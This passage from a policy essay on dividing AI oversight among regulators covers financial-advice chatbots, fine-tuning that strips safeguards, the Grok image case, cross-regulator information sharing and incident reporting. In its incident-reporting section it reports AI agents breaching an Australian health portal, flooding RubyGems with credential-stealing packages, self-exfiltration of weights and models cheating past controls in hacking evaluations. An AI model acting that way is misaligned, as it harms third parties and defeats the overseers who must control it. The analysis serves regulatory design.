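Separation may also be useful within the model layer. AISI depends on developers' cooperation, and they might share less if AISI could punish them for what it found. Ritchie would address this by keeping AISI separate from a new model regulator and strictly limiting the information that passes between them. He notes that AISI already keeps companies' confidential information from existing regulators, such as the competition authority.

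American aviation has used a similar arrangement since 1976. Pilots can confidentially report mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details and looks for patterns, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, although this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Anonymity would protect AI developers less, because there are so few frontier companies that it would often be easy to guess which one had reported a problem.

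Putting the two functions in separate offices isn't enough by itself. Biber describes how Congress broke up the US immigration service in 2002, partly because helping immigrants with applications conflicted with enforcing the law against them. The new bodies all belonged to the same government department. Applicants who feared that their information would reach enforcement officers would still need a legal limit on sharing it.

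Ritchie is just as worried about relying on developers' goodwill. Suppose a developer gains *F* from free government testing, but there is a probability *p* that the results will lead to legal trouble costing *L*. It will cooperate voluntarily when

*F* > *p* × *L*

If *F* is £2 million, *p* is 1% and *L* is £100 million, the expected cost is £1 million, which is less than *F*, so the developer cooperates. If a more dangerous model raises *p* to 5%, the expected cost rises to £5 million, which is more than *F*, and the developer has a reason to refuse. Voluntary access could therefore fail when the government needs it most. Separating AISI from the regulator wouldn't remove this problem because, as Ritchie notes, a warning from AISI could still help someone sue the developer for negligence.

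A legislature could make access compulsory without letting the evaluator punish developers for what it finds. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the model, and another body would penalize developers that refused. If the penalty were *K*, a developer would cooperate when *F* + *K* > *p* × *L*.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a registry that would make disclosure compulsory. Before deploying a frontier model in a country, a developer would have to tell the government the model's size and training data, what tests the developer had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The information would be confidential, and the developer wouldn't have to meet a safety standard. Developers would face penalties for fraud and for incomplete disclosure. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered,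 so an unregistered developer would lose business. Hadfield hopes the registry's staff would build the expertise for any regulator that later proved necessary.

The registry would not completely separate information-gathering from enforcement, because the government could suspend a model's registration if it discovered serious enough risks. A legal duty to disclose can force a company to hand over Model M, but it can't easily make an engineer mention a strange result she doesn't yet understand. She may be more willing to discuss it with an evaluator who can't fine her employer.

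Any promise of confidentiality would need an exception for immediate danger. If AISI found that Model M could take over a bank's network without help, someone would need the power to stop the release. But developers would know about the exception, and they have the strongest reason to hide the most alarming findings. As a possible compromise, the evaluator could warn the regulator without sharing the developer's confidential files. The regulator could then order its own tests and act on those results.

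## Products and companies that belong to both layers

Premise (4), that different parties can prevent different harms, is easy to apply when one company trains Model M and a bank sells a service built on it. It is harder when the developer offers Model M directly to the public, when a customer changes the model before using it, or when one company owns a model, a chatbot and the social network where people share what the chatbot makes. To decide which regulator should act in these cases, it helps to ask who controls the feature that causes the harm and who can see the harm.

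### Money advice from a general assistant

Suppose a woman asks the public assistant whether to overpay her mortgage or put more into her pension. It may ask about her age, her income and how much risk she can accept, and then recommend something. According to *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), an article by the Gibraltar law firm Hassans, the same answer from a regulated firm could well count as financial advice. The firm would then need authorisation, and would have to make sure the advice suited her, keep records of it and offer her a route to redress. The assistant's developer generally has none of these duties.

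This is because of the regulatory perimeter, the legal line between activities that a regulator may police and those it may not. In British finance, a company needs authorisation from the FCA if it carries out a specified activity, such as advising on investments, "by way of business". A bank that uses Model M to recommend a fund is clearly inside the perimeter. But the developer of a general assistant hasn't set out to give financial advice, and its user hasn't hired an adviser. The assistant's purpose depends on what the user asks, and general-purpose models caused the same difficulty for the EU's idea of an "intended purpose".

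The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions, eight focus groups and an online survey that Yonder Consulting ran in April 2026 with 5,026 adults who had everyday bank accounts.

Among people who had done at least one financial task, such as budgeting or investing, 16% had used AI to help. The figure was 20% for reviewing investments and 17% for managing debt, but only 7% for bills and subscriptions, so people seem to turn to AI more for difficult decisions. Most wanted information or suggestions and made the final choice themselves. But roughly a fifth to a quarter of those who used AI for their finances had uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements, much the same information a human adviser would ask for.

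In the summary, Mills writes that around 26% of people trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. The annex has a more cautious version, in which 26% agreed that such tools provide reliable financial information *or* advice, and 36% disagreed. Someone might agree because an assistant once explained compound interest correctly, but not trust it to choose their pension. Among people already using AI for their finances, 57% agreed.

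Only 40% of people knew that they would have no formal recourse if they took financial advice from a general assistant and it went wrong. The rest either didn't know or thought that protections existed. These percentages alone don't show how many of the 26% who trust the assistants also misunderstand their own position. It could be all of them or, in principle, none. Still, many people in the focus groups assumed that safeguards were in place.

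Customers of an authorised adviser can take a dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and a compensation scheme may cover their losses if the firm has failed. Someone who follows the assistant's advice has neither protection. Mills notes that general consumer law may provide redress in some cases, but the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has found that this law may need reform.

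The lack of an ombudsman also makes the harm harder to detect, because financial regulators learn about bad advice partly from complaints. The developer has a record of the conversation but is unlikely to find out if the user's pension runs short ten years later.

Mills also sees a large potential benefit, because only about 9% of people receive traditional financial advice and a general assistant costs little or nothing. Regulated firms complain that they can't compete on equal terms. Since April 2026 they have been able to offer "targeted support", which means recommendations for groups of people in similar circumstances. A recommendation for one person still counts as full advice, so an unregulated assistant can give more personal recommendations than a bank offering targeted support.

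Mills recommended that the FCA examine general-purpose assistants outside the perimeter within three to six months, by early January 2027 at the latest. The FCA would look at how people use them for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm results, and how tests such as "by way of business" apply to a conversation. It could then clarify its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are. Mills also wanted the FCA to have milder tools ready if harm emerged, such as the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury regulate a specific activity without requiring full authorisation.

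So far the FCA has preferred to clarify its perimeter rather than move it. On 13 October 2026 its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs that the perimeter might eventually have to move, but that this was a question for society and Parliament. He was not yet asking for new powers, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Six days later Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that its answer was not simply a bigger remit but "to make the existing boundary clearer" (COVER, *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice*). The FCA also announced that it would fold six of the review's seven recommendations into existing work (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026). The good-practice document it published the same day created no new expectations for firms, according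 to law-firm commentary in Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

The FCA expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial advice, and to back them with operational safeguards. In guidance aimed mainly at agents that act for consumers, it added that a company can't avoid needing authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Disclaimers could help the 60% who don't know they lack recourse, but they wouldn't give anyone access to an ombudsman. And when a recommendation mentions someone's own salary and mortgage, she may take little notice of a disclaimer that it isn't advice.

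Some lawyers doubt that the assistants are outside the regulatory perimeter. The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". If the FCA is wrong, it may already have the power to act against developers without Parliament extending the perimeter.

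Hassans thinks that bringing every general-purpose model inside the regulatory perimeter would be unworkable and would probably lead assistants to refuse all questions about money. The firm suggests that the regulator could grant a narrow permission, covering certain products or customers, and widen it as evidence accumulated. This seems more promising than an all-or-nothing rule, though somebody would still have to decide what evidence was good enough.

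The developer of Model M both trains the model and runs the assistant, but it can change how the assistant handles a pension question without retraining the model, for example by having it explain the options and refer the user to an authorised adviser. A model regulator would have little idea whether that change was enough, while the FCA routinely makes such judgments. So the FCA is the better choice to supervise the assistant's financial advice, and the model regulator can supervise the same company's training and capability evaluations. Large British banks already answer to two regulators in this way.

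### When a customer changes the model

Fine-tuning makes a model better at a task if the data contain many good examples of it. A company can also improve a model without changing its weights, by connecting it to a search engine or writing software that has it plan its work and choose among several answers. Most of the techniques that Williams and colleagues describe improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

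Fine-tuning can undo a trained refusal because the refusal is only a pattern in the model's parameters, and further training can change that pattern while leaving most of the model's knowledge in place. This can happen by accident. One experiment that Williams and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets made models more willing to comply with dangerous requests.

The medical-software company might therefore weaken Model M's refusals just by training it on patient notes. A medical regulator that tested only the triage product's accuracy wouldn't notice. This may not matter much while only nurses can use the product, but it would matter more if the company published the modified weights. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of modified models causing concrete harm. They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that the modification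 caused the harm.

Williams and colleagues compare three ways for governments to respond when downstream developers modify AI models. The most direct is to regulate those developers, for example by requiring them to register, test the modified model and repair its safeguards. A regulator could then act directly against a dangerous modification. But there are very many downstream developers. When Williams and colleagues wrote, Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft had a service that let organisations modify OpenAI's models, and the number using it grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Small companies would find compliance hardest, and many wouldn't know enough about the original model to do the tests well.

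Another approach is to put the duty on the original developer. The law could require it to test how modifications might make the model more dangerous, check who its customers are, monitor their fine-tuning and withdraw access from those who break the rules. As a safety margin, it could also have to treat the model as somewhat more capable than it appears in tests. This approach keeps the number of regulated companies small, but much of it is impractical once the developer has published the weights. Even a hosted service can miss harmful fine-tuning. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, without triggering the service's checks. A cautious developer might also ban useful modifications to protect itself, and a less scrupulous one could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the developer to do.

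Governments could instead rely on liability, clarifying when a downstream developer must pay for harm it carelessly caused. Courts can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw, and companies whose models harm nobody would pay little. But victims would have to show what a developer did wrong without being able to examine its model, and liability law develops slowly.

Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and, once the law regulates the original developers, require them to account for likely modifications. They would regulate downstream developers directly only if those measures proved insufficient. Even then, the rules would apply only to those who had modified a model the law already covered, and who had either knowingly weakened its safeguards in a significant way or had some other reason to think the change created an unacceptable risk. These developers would have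 to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that they had dealt with the problem.

The European Commission chose a simpler test in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a model developer's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission describes this threshold as indicative. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it can instead use a third of a fixed number. That number is 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model in the Act's most heavily regulated class.

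Suppose that training Model M took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>. If the medical-software company fine-tunes the model with 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or 0.1% of the original compute, it would have to do more than 300 times as much training to become the provider of a model. It would still have duties as the provider of the triage product. A competitor that continued Model M's training for another 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 40% of the original compute, would exceed the threshold and become the provider of a model.

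This threshold measures how much work the modifier has done, but removing a safeguard takes very little. Dolphin, the modified version of Qwen 2 that Howard discussed, took about 0.03% of the original training time, roughly a thousandth of the share the Commission set as its threshold. The techniques that Williams and colleagues describe can make a model much more capable with less than 1% of the work of the original training. A modifier could therefore make a model much more dangerous and still count under EU law as someone who only uses it.

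The Commission's test still has practical advantages. Nobody has to examine hundreds of thousands of models to apply it, and a company that uses a third of the compute needed to train a frontier model is in practice a developer. The approach of Williams and colleagues would better cover a company that openly sells a model without safeguards. It would do little about an anonymous person who removes safeguards to commit a crime, because that person won't register.

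Which regulator can help therefore depends a good deal on how the developer releases the model. When customers modify Model M on the developer's computers, the developer can usually see the fine-tuning data and can close the account, so a model regulator can work through the developer. Once the weights are public, only the modifier controls the changes and may be the only one who knows about them, so a model regulator would have to concentrate on what the developer tests before release. In both cases the medical regulator remains responsible for whether the triage product works, since hospitals and patients are the ones who will see it fail.

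### Grok's sexualised images

xAI trains the Grok models and runs the Grok chatbot. Since 2025 it has also owned the social network X, where users can prompt Grok by mentioning its account in a reply. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, many users replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or less. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly, often directly under the original photograph, and some of them showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, though the group couldn't tell from the sample how many of the people shown had consented.

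Authorities in many countries reacted within weeks, mostly using laws they already had:

| Authority | First major step in 2026 | Law | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | 2 January: ordered X to remove illegal content and review Grok | Information Technology Act and its rules for online platforms | X |
| Indonesia's communications ministry | 10 January: blocked Grok | Rules for private online services | The chatbot |
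| Malaysia's communications regulator | 11 January: blocked Grok | Communications and Multimedia Act | The chatbot |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | 12 January: opened an investigation | Online Safety Act | X |
| California's attorney general | 14 January: opened an investigation | State laws on sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults | xAI |
| European Commission | 26 January: opened formal proceedings | Digital Services Act | X |
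| UK Information Commissioner's Office | 3 February: opened investigations | Data protection law | X and xAI |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | 17 February: opened an inquiry | General Data Protection Regulation | X |

None of these authorities relied on a law about frontier models. Most acted against the platform or the chatbot, and the two data protection authorities asked whether the companies had lawfully used the personal data of the people in the photographs.

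On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office complained that this turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January, X said that it had stopped everyone, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images on X in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access to Grok by early February after X gave them assurances. The formal investigations by Ofcom, the European Commission and the data protection authorities were all still open at the end of February.

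These remedies changed the platform and the product. A limit that depends on the user's country, or on whether he uses X or another app, can't come from the model's weights alone. The model evidently kept the underlying ability, because Reuters journalists who tested the Grok chatbot after the January changes found that it would still make sexualised images from their photographs, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

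The case complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model can't detect consent. X had information the model lacked about whether the person requesting an edit had also posted the photograph, so it could have let Grok edit only a user's own posts. That wouldn't have stopped a man who saved a stranger's photograph and posted it as his own, so a broader limit on editing pictures of real people would still have been useful. Consent makes no difference when the subject is a child. A limit on sexual images of children should therefore be built into the model as far as possible, so that it applies in every product, with filters as a further precaution.

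The harm was also much easier to see on X than in the separate Grok app. On X, victims found the images under their own photographs, and journalists and regulators could count them. In the app, a user could make the same image privately, and only xAI could have known about it until he shared it.

The British regulator Ofcom could investigate X because X lets users share content with each other. In February it said it couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in certain circumstances. The government said the same month that it would close this gap. Until it did, Ofcom's power to act over an image depended on which of the company's products had made it.

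Ofcom and the European Commission are well placed to deal with how images spread on X. A regulator of the chatbot has to deal with the editing feature wherever people use it. A model regulator could require the developer to test, before any product includes the model, whether it will make sexual images of children. The EU's AI Act partly combines regulating the chatbot and regulating the model by giving one office powers over some products that a model's own developer builds.

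One company owned the model, the chatbot and the platform, so it could have fixed all three without negotiating with anyone, or chosen to fix only some of them. A regulator with powers only over X could have demanded nothing more once Grok stopped answering such requests on X, even if the Grok app kept producing the same pictures.

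## Sharing information and tracing responsibility across regulators

xAI could examine its own model, chatbot and social network to find out how Grok had made an image. Nobody has such a view of the triage product, because the developer, the medical-software company and the hospital each see only part of it. If different regulators supervise them, as premise (6) recommends, the regulators need to share what they know. They also need a way to decide who caused a harm that several parties could have prevented.

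### A missing "not"

Suppose Model M sometimes overlooks the word "not" in hurried writing. A nurse types "pain not easing", and the triage product treats the pain as easing. The developer knows what was in the training data, which might explain the flaw. A model regulator may have test results in which the flaw slightly lowers the language score. The medical regulator has reports of patients whom hospitals sent home too early. The financial regulator has complaints from bank customers who were told to buy shares after writing that they did not want to risk their savings.

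Even the reports from hospitals may look harmless one at a time. Suppose each of ten hospitals normally misses four cases of some condition a month, and the flaw raises this to six. If missed cases occur at random, a hospital without the flaw would still miss six or more about one month in five, so none of the ten has much reason to worry. Across all ten, the monthly total would rise from 40 to 60, and a total that high would occur by chance only about one month in 500. A medical regulator that collects figures from every hospital can detect the increase. But it doesn't see the bank's complaints, and it can't easily test whether the model is the common cause.

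Regulators can't simply pool their files, partly because disclosing confidential information can be a crime. In Britain, FCA staff commit a crime if they pass on a firm's confidential information without consent, unless regulations allow it. American federal employees can be prosecuted for disclosing trade secrets without legal authority. Without such rules, companies would tell regulators less. A description of Model M's training data might help a rival build a similar model, and a detailed account of how a safeguard failed might help a criminal defeat it. If the government classifies a test result, most of the medical regulator's staff can't read it, even if it is highly relevant to patients.

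Regulators could avoid much of this difficulty by exchanging conclusions. The medical regulator doesn't need the training data if somebody can tell it that Model M misreads negatives in 3% of short notes. But whoever reports this must have seen the confidential results and know that nurses write short notes. A model regulator that had never dealt with a hospital might record the flaw as a minor language error and tell nobody.

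### What EU developers must pass on

The EU's AI Act deals with part of the problem by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build those models into their own systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own legal duties. Among other things, it must cover the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture and number of parameters, the size and format of the inputs it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act also promise to answer customers' requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

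The minimum list doesn't include the results of capability evaluations or of attempts to break the model's safeguards. Those results go in a separate set of documents for regulators, which only developers of the most capable models must prepare in full. The medical-software company could therefore learn how many parameters Model M has without learning that it overlooks the word "not". The company could argue that the flaw is a limitation it needs to understand, but only if it already suspected a problem. The developer may also withhold trade secrets, and developers of open-source models are exempt unless their models are among the most capable.

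The documentation also goes only to the company that builds the product, so the hospital doesn't receive it directly and the medical regulator has to ask the company for a copy. The duty doesn't require the company to tell the developer what goes wrong in hospitals.

### A confidential file that many products can use

In the US, a company that makes an ingredient for other companies' drugs may not want them to know its manufacturing process, but the FDA can't judge the drugs without that information. The supplier can submit it directly to the FDA in a drug master file, then give each drug company a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file when reviewing that company's application. This lets the FDA review the drug without the drug company seeing the confidential part of the file.

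The FDA normally reviews the file when an application relies on it and doesn't approve it separately, because an ingredient may be suitable for a skin cream but not for an injection. If the FDA finds a problem, it gives the details to the supplier and tells the drug company only that the file is deficient. A supplier that changes the file must notify every company it has authorised to use it.

A similar file for Model M could contain the developer's test results, known failures and a description of the training data. Someone with access to the file could check, for example, whether the patient records used to test the triage product were also in Model M's training data. The medical-software company can't tell on its own, and the developer may refuse to show it the data.

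Several features of the drug system would be hard to copy. The FDA both holds the file and decides whether to approve the drug, whereas the regulators of medicine, banking and employment would all need to consult the file for Model M. Giving each a copy would increase the chance of a leak. A model regulator could instead keep the only copy and answer the others' questions, perhaps using the registry that Hadfield proposes. Legislators would have to permit this, and the model regulator would need enough staff to reply before a hospital had to decide whether to buy the product.

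The developer would also need a reason to cooperate. An ingredient supplier opens a file because drug companies would otherwise buy from someone else. The developer of Model M may earn so little from medicine that it would rather lose the customer than describe its training data. The law could require a file from any developer that knowingly sells its model for medical use, but some developers would then forbid medical use in their terms.

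The medical regulator would learn less from even a complete file than the FDA learns from a drug master file. Chemists can check a batch of an ingredient against a purity specification, but nobody has a comparable specification for a general-purpose model, so the regulator would still need evidence from patients.

### Who caused the wrong decision?

Suppose the triage product gives low priority to a man with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and a nurse sends him home. The developer had updated Model M that month. The hospital had connected the product to a new records system, which cuts off long notes. The nurse had seen the man shivering but followed the product's rating.

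In England, the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals, so it could investigate the new connection. The Nursing and Midwifery Council could examine the nurse's conduct. A model regulator, if England had one, would look at the update. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices, would probably start with the medical-software company, which may not have changed anything.

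An investigator could separate some of these causes by taking the stored notes of 200 patients who turned out to have sepsis and running them through each combination of model and records system. In this invented example, the product misses the following numbers of patients:

| | Old records system | New records system |
|---|---|---|
| Old version of Model M | 20 | 24 |
| Updated Model M | 22 | 50 |

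The update alone adds two missed cases and the new records system alone adds four. Together they add 30, so 24 come from the combination. Perhaps the updated model gives more weight to the end of a note, which the new system cuts off. A model regulator that tested the update with complete notes could honestly report almost no harm, and so could a hospital inspector who tested the new system with the old model.

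This test can't show whether the nurse was at fault. To judge that, an investigator would need to know what the screen showed, what she had been told about the product's limits, and whether she had learned to ignore her own doubts after dozens of earlier false alarms. If she had, the hospital's training or the choice of alarm threshold may be more to blame than she is.

The test also works only if the parties have kept the right records. The developer must be able to run the old version of Model M, the hospital must have the notes exactly as the product received them, and the medical-software company must know which version produced each rating. Hospitals and software companies could require some of this by contract. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) advises businesses that use another company's AI agent to specify each party's access to records of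 the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the controls in place. A hospital may have too little bargaining power to get such terms from a large developer, which is a reason to set minimum requirements in law.

Somebody also has to lead the investigation. After an American air accident, the National Transportation Safety Board leads the inquiry, and the aircraft's manufacturer and the aviation regulator contribute their expertise. The Board looks for causes and can't punish anyone. For the triage product, the medical regulator will usually hear about the patient first, so a law could let it open the case and require the model regulator and the developer to answer its questions. The regulators could then decide on penalties using the same account of what happened.

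A simpler answer is to hold one company responsible whatever the cause. Financial regulation works roughly like this. The Paypers reports that the FCA expects a regulated firm and its senior managers to remain responsible for compliance when another company supplies the AI. Customers then know whom to pursue, and the firm can try to recover its losses from the developer.

But making only the downstream company responsible may lead the developer to do less for safety. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a researcher describes a mathematical study of this problem, written with Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari. A developer and a company that adapts its model each choose how much to spend on safety and performance, and a regulator can set a minimum safety standard for either or both. Suppose the regulator sets a weak standard for the downstream company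 alone, one no higher than the safety the companies would have reached anyway. The developer may then cut its own safety effort by more than the downstream company adds, which leaves the product less safe than it would have been with no rule.

Well-chosen standards for both companies can avoid this, because each can invest knowing that the other must do its share. In some cases, both companies also earn more. The study is theoretical, so it can't show that the FCA's approach has made developers careless, but it gives regulators a reason to watch whether developers do less testing for medical or financial use once their customers become responsible for it.

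### The Medicare portal

A regulator can't trace responsibility for an incident that nobody reports to it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach became public only after the Hugging Face incident in July. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* compares the breach with the Hugging Face incident and with one in May, when OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

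| Incident | Month in 2026 | Did OpenAI tell the EU's AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | May | No |
| Australian health portal | June | It hasn't said |
| Hugging Face | July | Yes |

The EU's AI Act may not have required OpenAI to report the Australian breach. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote it for products with a particular use and didn't adapt it when they added rules for models. An agent could break into a portal on another continent and read private records without clearly meeting this definition.

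LawAI thinks even the Hugging Face breach may fall outside the literal definition, because "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines say developers should also report serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. One example is a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment, which suggests the attacker can be the model itself. LawAI finds this reading persuasive, but the guidelines don't bind the courts.

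It is also unclear which models the duty covers. The Act applies most clearly to models on the EU market. The Hugging Face breach involved both the internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, so OpenAI had a relatively clear reason to report it. A developer could argue that it has no duty to report a future incident involving only unreleased models.

Even a prompt report to the AI Office might not have helped Australia. The Act allows EU authorities to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, but doesn't require them to. The people running the portal and those responsible for patients' privacy most needed to know. A reporting law could require whoever receives a report to warn the affected organisation and its regulator within a day or two, leaving out the developer's secrets.

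California's law has similar gaps. According to LawAI, developers must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. LawAI would require developers to report these events whether or not they cause harm, along with any attack that a model carries out by itself and any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls. Developers can recognise these events without first judging how much they increase the risk of a catastrophe.

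The last category could produce too many reports to read, because some of the cheating that AISI found in its hacking evaluations would presumably count as getting around controls. It might be better to require an immediate report when a model reaches a system outside the test, and a periodic summary of other cases.

Developers also need a reason to report incidents that make them look bad. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith, or that the law could protect them from penalties, as in aviation. In November 2026, several governments and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed a French-led declaration on early warnings of "serious cyber and AI control incidents". The declaration is voluntary, and Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without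 ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that such promises don't work without regulators to follow them up.

### One agent, four regulators

A single product can also concern several regulators when nothing has gone wrong. British regulators discuss such products in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose members are the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and Ofcom. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) considers AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A shopping agent could raise issues of personal data for the ICO, payments for the FCA, illegal content for Ofcom, and misleading claims for the CMA. The paper, which isn't official policy, accepts that responsibility becomes harder to establish when several agents interact and one agent's errors affect the next.

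Data protection law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which follows the controller's instructions. One AI agent may combine a model, a planning program, extra tools and a data source from four different companies. SCL's *When AI Acts* points out that working out which of them is the controller is much harder than for ordinary software.

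In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, send emails and book travel, in the United States. On 30 October, the four regulators published a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to such agents. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators asked businesses to consider how a user gives an agent permission to act, who is responsible for mistakes, and how consumers can put them right.

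On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter from the four regulators to ministers, including the Chancellor and the minister for AI. The regulators wanted companies to approach them early, meet the legal requirements before launch, and check later changes against the same requirements. Some companies had done so, but the regulators complained that engagement had "not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

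Muse reached Britain eight days later. The CMA (2026) reported that Meta had made its terms fairer after discussions with it. The ICO secured a voluntary agreement that Meta would report to it as the product developed. Unlike the American version, the British one couldn't read bank balances or give personalised financial guidance, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026), and Meta said it would add banking connections only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any necessary licences.

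But Meta declined the FCA's offer to test Muse together before launch, as Realtid's *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent* reports, citing WIRED. The FCA had wanted to see how Muse behaved with ordinary consumers, including when it made payments. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said that such tests usually take weeks or months to prepare and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the previous month. The joint letter didn't give the FCA any power to require the test.

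Freeman and Rossi's work on American agencies helps explain what the forum could and couldn't do. They distinguish four types of coordination: consultation, formal agreements between agencies, joint policymaking, and management by the president. Consultation can be optional, or the law can require one agency to ask another's opinion, respond to it publicly, or even get its consent. Agreements typically settle who does what and how the agencies share information, but courts usually can't enforce them. In joint policymaking, agencies write rules or guidance together. In 2010, two agencies issued matching rules on cars' fuel economy and greenhouse gas emissions so that manufacturers could design one fleet to satisfy both. The president can also order agencies to cooperate or settle their disputes.

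The DRCF is mostly optional consultation. It lets four regulators compare what a company has told each of them and notice when they are about to make inconsistent demands. It can also save consumers work. Before the launch of Muse, the four set up a single online form for reporting problems with an agent, whether they involved privacy, payments or unfair treatment. Someone whose agent bought the wrong insurance doesn't have to know which regulator is responsible, and the regulators may see a pattern that none would have found in its own complaints.

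The forum also does some joint policymaking, such as the October statement and the consumer advice that the CMA and ICO wrote together. But the regulators still set binding requirements separately, under their own laws and at different times. The CMA had already published guidance on AI agents when Muse arrived, but the ICO's isn't due until spring 2027, according to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026). A company designing an agent now has to guess whether the ICO's guidance will be consistent with the CMA's.

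The DRCF has no legal existence apart from its members. The DRCF's *Call for Views* (2025) told respondents that anything they sent to the forum would count as sent to all four regulators. This works for information that a company gives willingly, but not for documents that one regulator obtained under a legal duty of confidentiality. The forum also can't order a member to investigate, or decide whose case comes first if an AI agent commits fraud using personal data. Ashurst's *Exploring risk and regulatory remits in the emerging landscape of agentic AI* identifies this order of enforcement as unsettled.

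British ministers could do some of what Freeman and Rossi describe presidents doing, though they have less control over independent regulators. They could also ask Parliament for stronger forms of consultation. For Model M, the most useful form would require the model regulator to reply within a fixed time when a sector regulator reports a suspected fault in the model, and to give reasons if it decides not to investigate. The DRCF couldn't provide this for the triage product even informally, because neither AISI nor any medical regulator is a member.

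## Model updates, conflicting orders and shared failures

Even if the law required a model regulator to answer a medical regulator's questions about Model M, the answers could soon be out of date, because the developer can change the model at any time. Two regulators may also want the model to behave in incompatible ways, and one fault in the model can affect many hospitals, banks or employers at once.

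### When the model changes after approval

Suppose a medical regulator has reviewed the evidence on the triage product and allowed hospitals to use it. Model M's developer then replaces the model with a newer version that scores better on most tests. The triage product may immediately start behaving differently, even though the medical-software company hasn't changed it.

An update can break a product even if the model has become more capable. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on a set of programming problems. The share of answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person would have deleted the marks, but a product that passed the answers straight to another program would have stopped working.

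British financial firms have the same worry. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record industry members saying in February that firms may have little control over suppliers' changes and often learn of them at short notice.

Manufacturers of medical devices, including software, normally need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. For the triage product, this procedure would work roughly as follows.

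1. The medical-software company lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the product on notes from more hospitals to raise its sensitivity from 90% to 93%. The product's intended use must stay the same.
2. It writes a protocol for each change. This sets out which data it will use, how it will retrain the product, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users.
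3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.
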